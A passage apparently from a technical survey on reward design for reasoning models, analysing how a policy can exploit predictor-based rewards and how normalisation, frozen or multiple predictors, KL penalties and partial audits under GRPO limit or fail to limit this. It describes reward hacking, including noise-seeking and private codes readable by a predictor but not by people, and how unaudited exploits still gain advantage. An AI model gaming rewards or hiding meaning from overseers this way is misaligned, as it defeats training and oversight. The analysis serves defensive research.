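If the policy can raise L₀, it can earn more reward without lowering L. In the easy item above, raising L₀ from 0.10 to 1.0 while L stays at 0.05 increases the subtracted reward from 0.05 to 0.95 and the proportional reward from 50% to 95%. Dividing by L₀ caps the gain at 100%, but most of the incentive remains. GRPO-style centring cancels the effect, as with RLP, unless the method first clips the gain or applies thresholds to it.

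Freezing the baseline predictor stops the policy from making the baseline worse, but the baseline then goes out of date. Suppose the policy is also the predictor and learns to predict an answer directly, so that its loss without any reasoning falls from 1.0 to 0.4 nats. An empty chain of thought then gets a reward of 0.6, because the baseline is still frozen at 1.0. The average reward would look good even if the policy had stopped reasoning.

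The same percentage error in the estimated noise floor causes a larger reward error on noisier items. If an item's loss is 2.4 nats, all of it noise, and the estimated floor is 5% too low, the item yields a reward of 0.12 nats on every visit, indefinitely. That is more than the easy item's starting loss. Curiosity-Critic's estimate was accurate to within 5% on its grid, but all the random cells there had the same floor, and text is unlikely to be so uniform. If the estimate is too high, the policy ignores things it could learn from. With a floor set at 3.0, the hard item would yield no reward even if 0.6 of its 3.0 nats were learnable.

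Using the estimated floor in a denominator makes the mistake worse. If the hard item's true floor is 2.4 but the estimate is 2.9, the fall from 3.0 to 2.5 counts as 500% of the possible gain.

Some methods train a separate model to estimate the difficulty or the bias. *CoLD* (2025) does this for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and tend to prefer longer steps. It trains an estimator alongside the reward model to predict the part of the score that comes from length, and subtracts that part when choosing between solutions. Curiosity-Critic and the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues also use learned normalisers, which estimate noise.

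An estimator of this kind captures whatever correlates with high scores, whether or not it deserves credit. If longer steps are better on difficult problems because those problems need more working, subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some real quality. The policy can also influence an estimator that keeps training on its outputs. A policy that wrote poor long answers for a while could lower the estimator's predictions for long answers, and then earn extra credit for long answers of ordinary quality. This follows from the design of such rewards. *CoLD* does not face this problem when it only selects among finished solutions, because selection doesn't update the policy.

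### Corrections that do not adjust for difficulty

Normalisation is meant to stop a policy from gaining extra reward from easy targets. It leaves three other exploits at least partly open: seeking noise, becoming predictable, and writing in a private code that the predictor can decode but people can't. The table shows how much other corrections limit each one.

| Correction | Seeking noise | Becoming predictable | Private codes |
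|---|---|---|---|
| Targets fixed in advance | Closed | Closed | Open if the policy sees the target |
| Frozen predictor | Open | Open | Partly closed |
| Held-out predictor | Open | Open | Detects codes that only one predictor knows |
| Several predictors | Open | Open | Closed unless they share a weakness |
| KL penalty | Partly closed | Slowed | Partly closed |
| Independent checks | Closed where the check applies | Closed where the check applies | Closed where the check applies |

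Most of these entries are inferences from how the rewards work. Ablations have tested the KL penalty directly, and it delayed but did not prevent the collapse of models rewarded for certainty. No experiment appears to compare frozen, held-out and multiple predictors on the same reward.

Fixing the target is harder when it is the model's own behaviour, which changes during training. Pres and colleagues scored each stated rule against the current model's most likely response. They mention that using the original model's response would tie the rules to a fixed target, but that would reward the model for describing how it behaved before training rather than how it behaves now.

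The policy can still exploit a frozen predictor's blind spots. Freezing also makes a surprise reward worse, because the error never falls, even on things a predictor could learn. A held-out predictor, not used in training, can show whether a gain depends on the particular predictor that was, as Dingeto's replacement reconstructor did. It works only as a test, because once its score becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit its weaknesses too.

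How the designers combine scores from several predictors affects which responses are favoured. Suppose a code saves 2 nats for one predictor and nothing for three others, while an honest description saves 0.4 nats for all four. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so rewarding the average still favours the code. Rewarding the lowest score would give the code 0 and the description 0.4. Using the lowest score also fails if the predictors are too similar. Pres and colleagues' eight jurors were copies of one model, and all eight accepted a rule that had nothing to do with the response.

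How well a KL penalty protects against an exploit depends on the reference model. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and earns one more point than an honest output, and the penalty's coefficient β is 1. With a frozen reference, the best policy multiplies the exploit's odds by e, about 2.7, so the exploit stays extremely rare. Zhang's method instead uses the latest policy that generated the training data as the reference, because the method is meant to learn from slightly outdated samples. If training reached the best policy each time and then reset the reference, the odds would grow by a factor of 2.7 every round, and after 14 rounds the exploit would make up 55% of outputs.

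Many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty. Liu and colleagues omit it, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. A predictor may not, so their reason for dropping the penalty doesn't apply when a predictor replaces the checker.

Independent checks can catch any of the three exploits, but thorough checks take a lot of work, so designers may check only some outputs. A standard way to compensate is to divide each correction by the probability that an output is checked. If the checker examines one output in ten, it applies ten times the usual correction to each exploit it finds, so the average correction is the same as if it checked every output.

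*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that this fails under GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If only one output in a group of K is caught, its advantage can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K, however large the penalty. With eight outputs, that limit is about −2.5. As the penalty grows, the advantage of each of the other seven outputs approaches about +0.35, even if the output is an exploit that the checker missed.

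The paper measures how strongly the update favours exploits in a group of four exploits and four honest failures. The value is +0.468 with no checks and −0.468 when every output is checked. With partial checks and enlarged penalties, it is +0.016, so on average the update still slightly favours the exploits. The paper proposes checking every output in a few randomly chosen groups, standardising as usual, and only then scaling up the resulting change in the advantages. This makes the expected update match that of a full audit.
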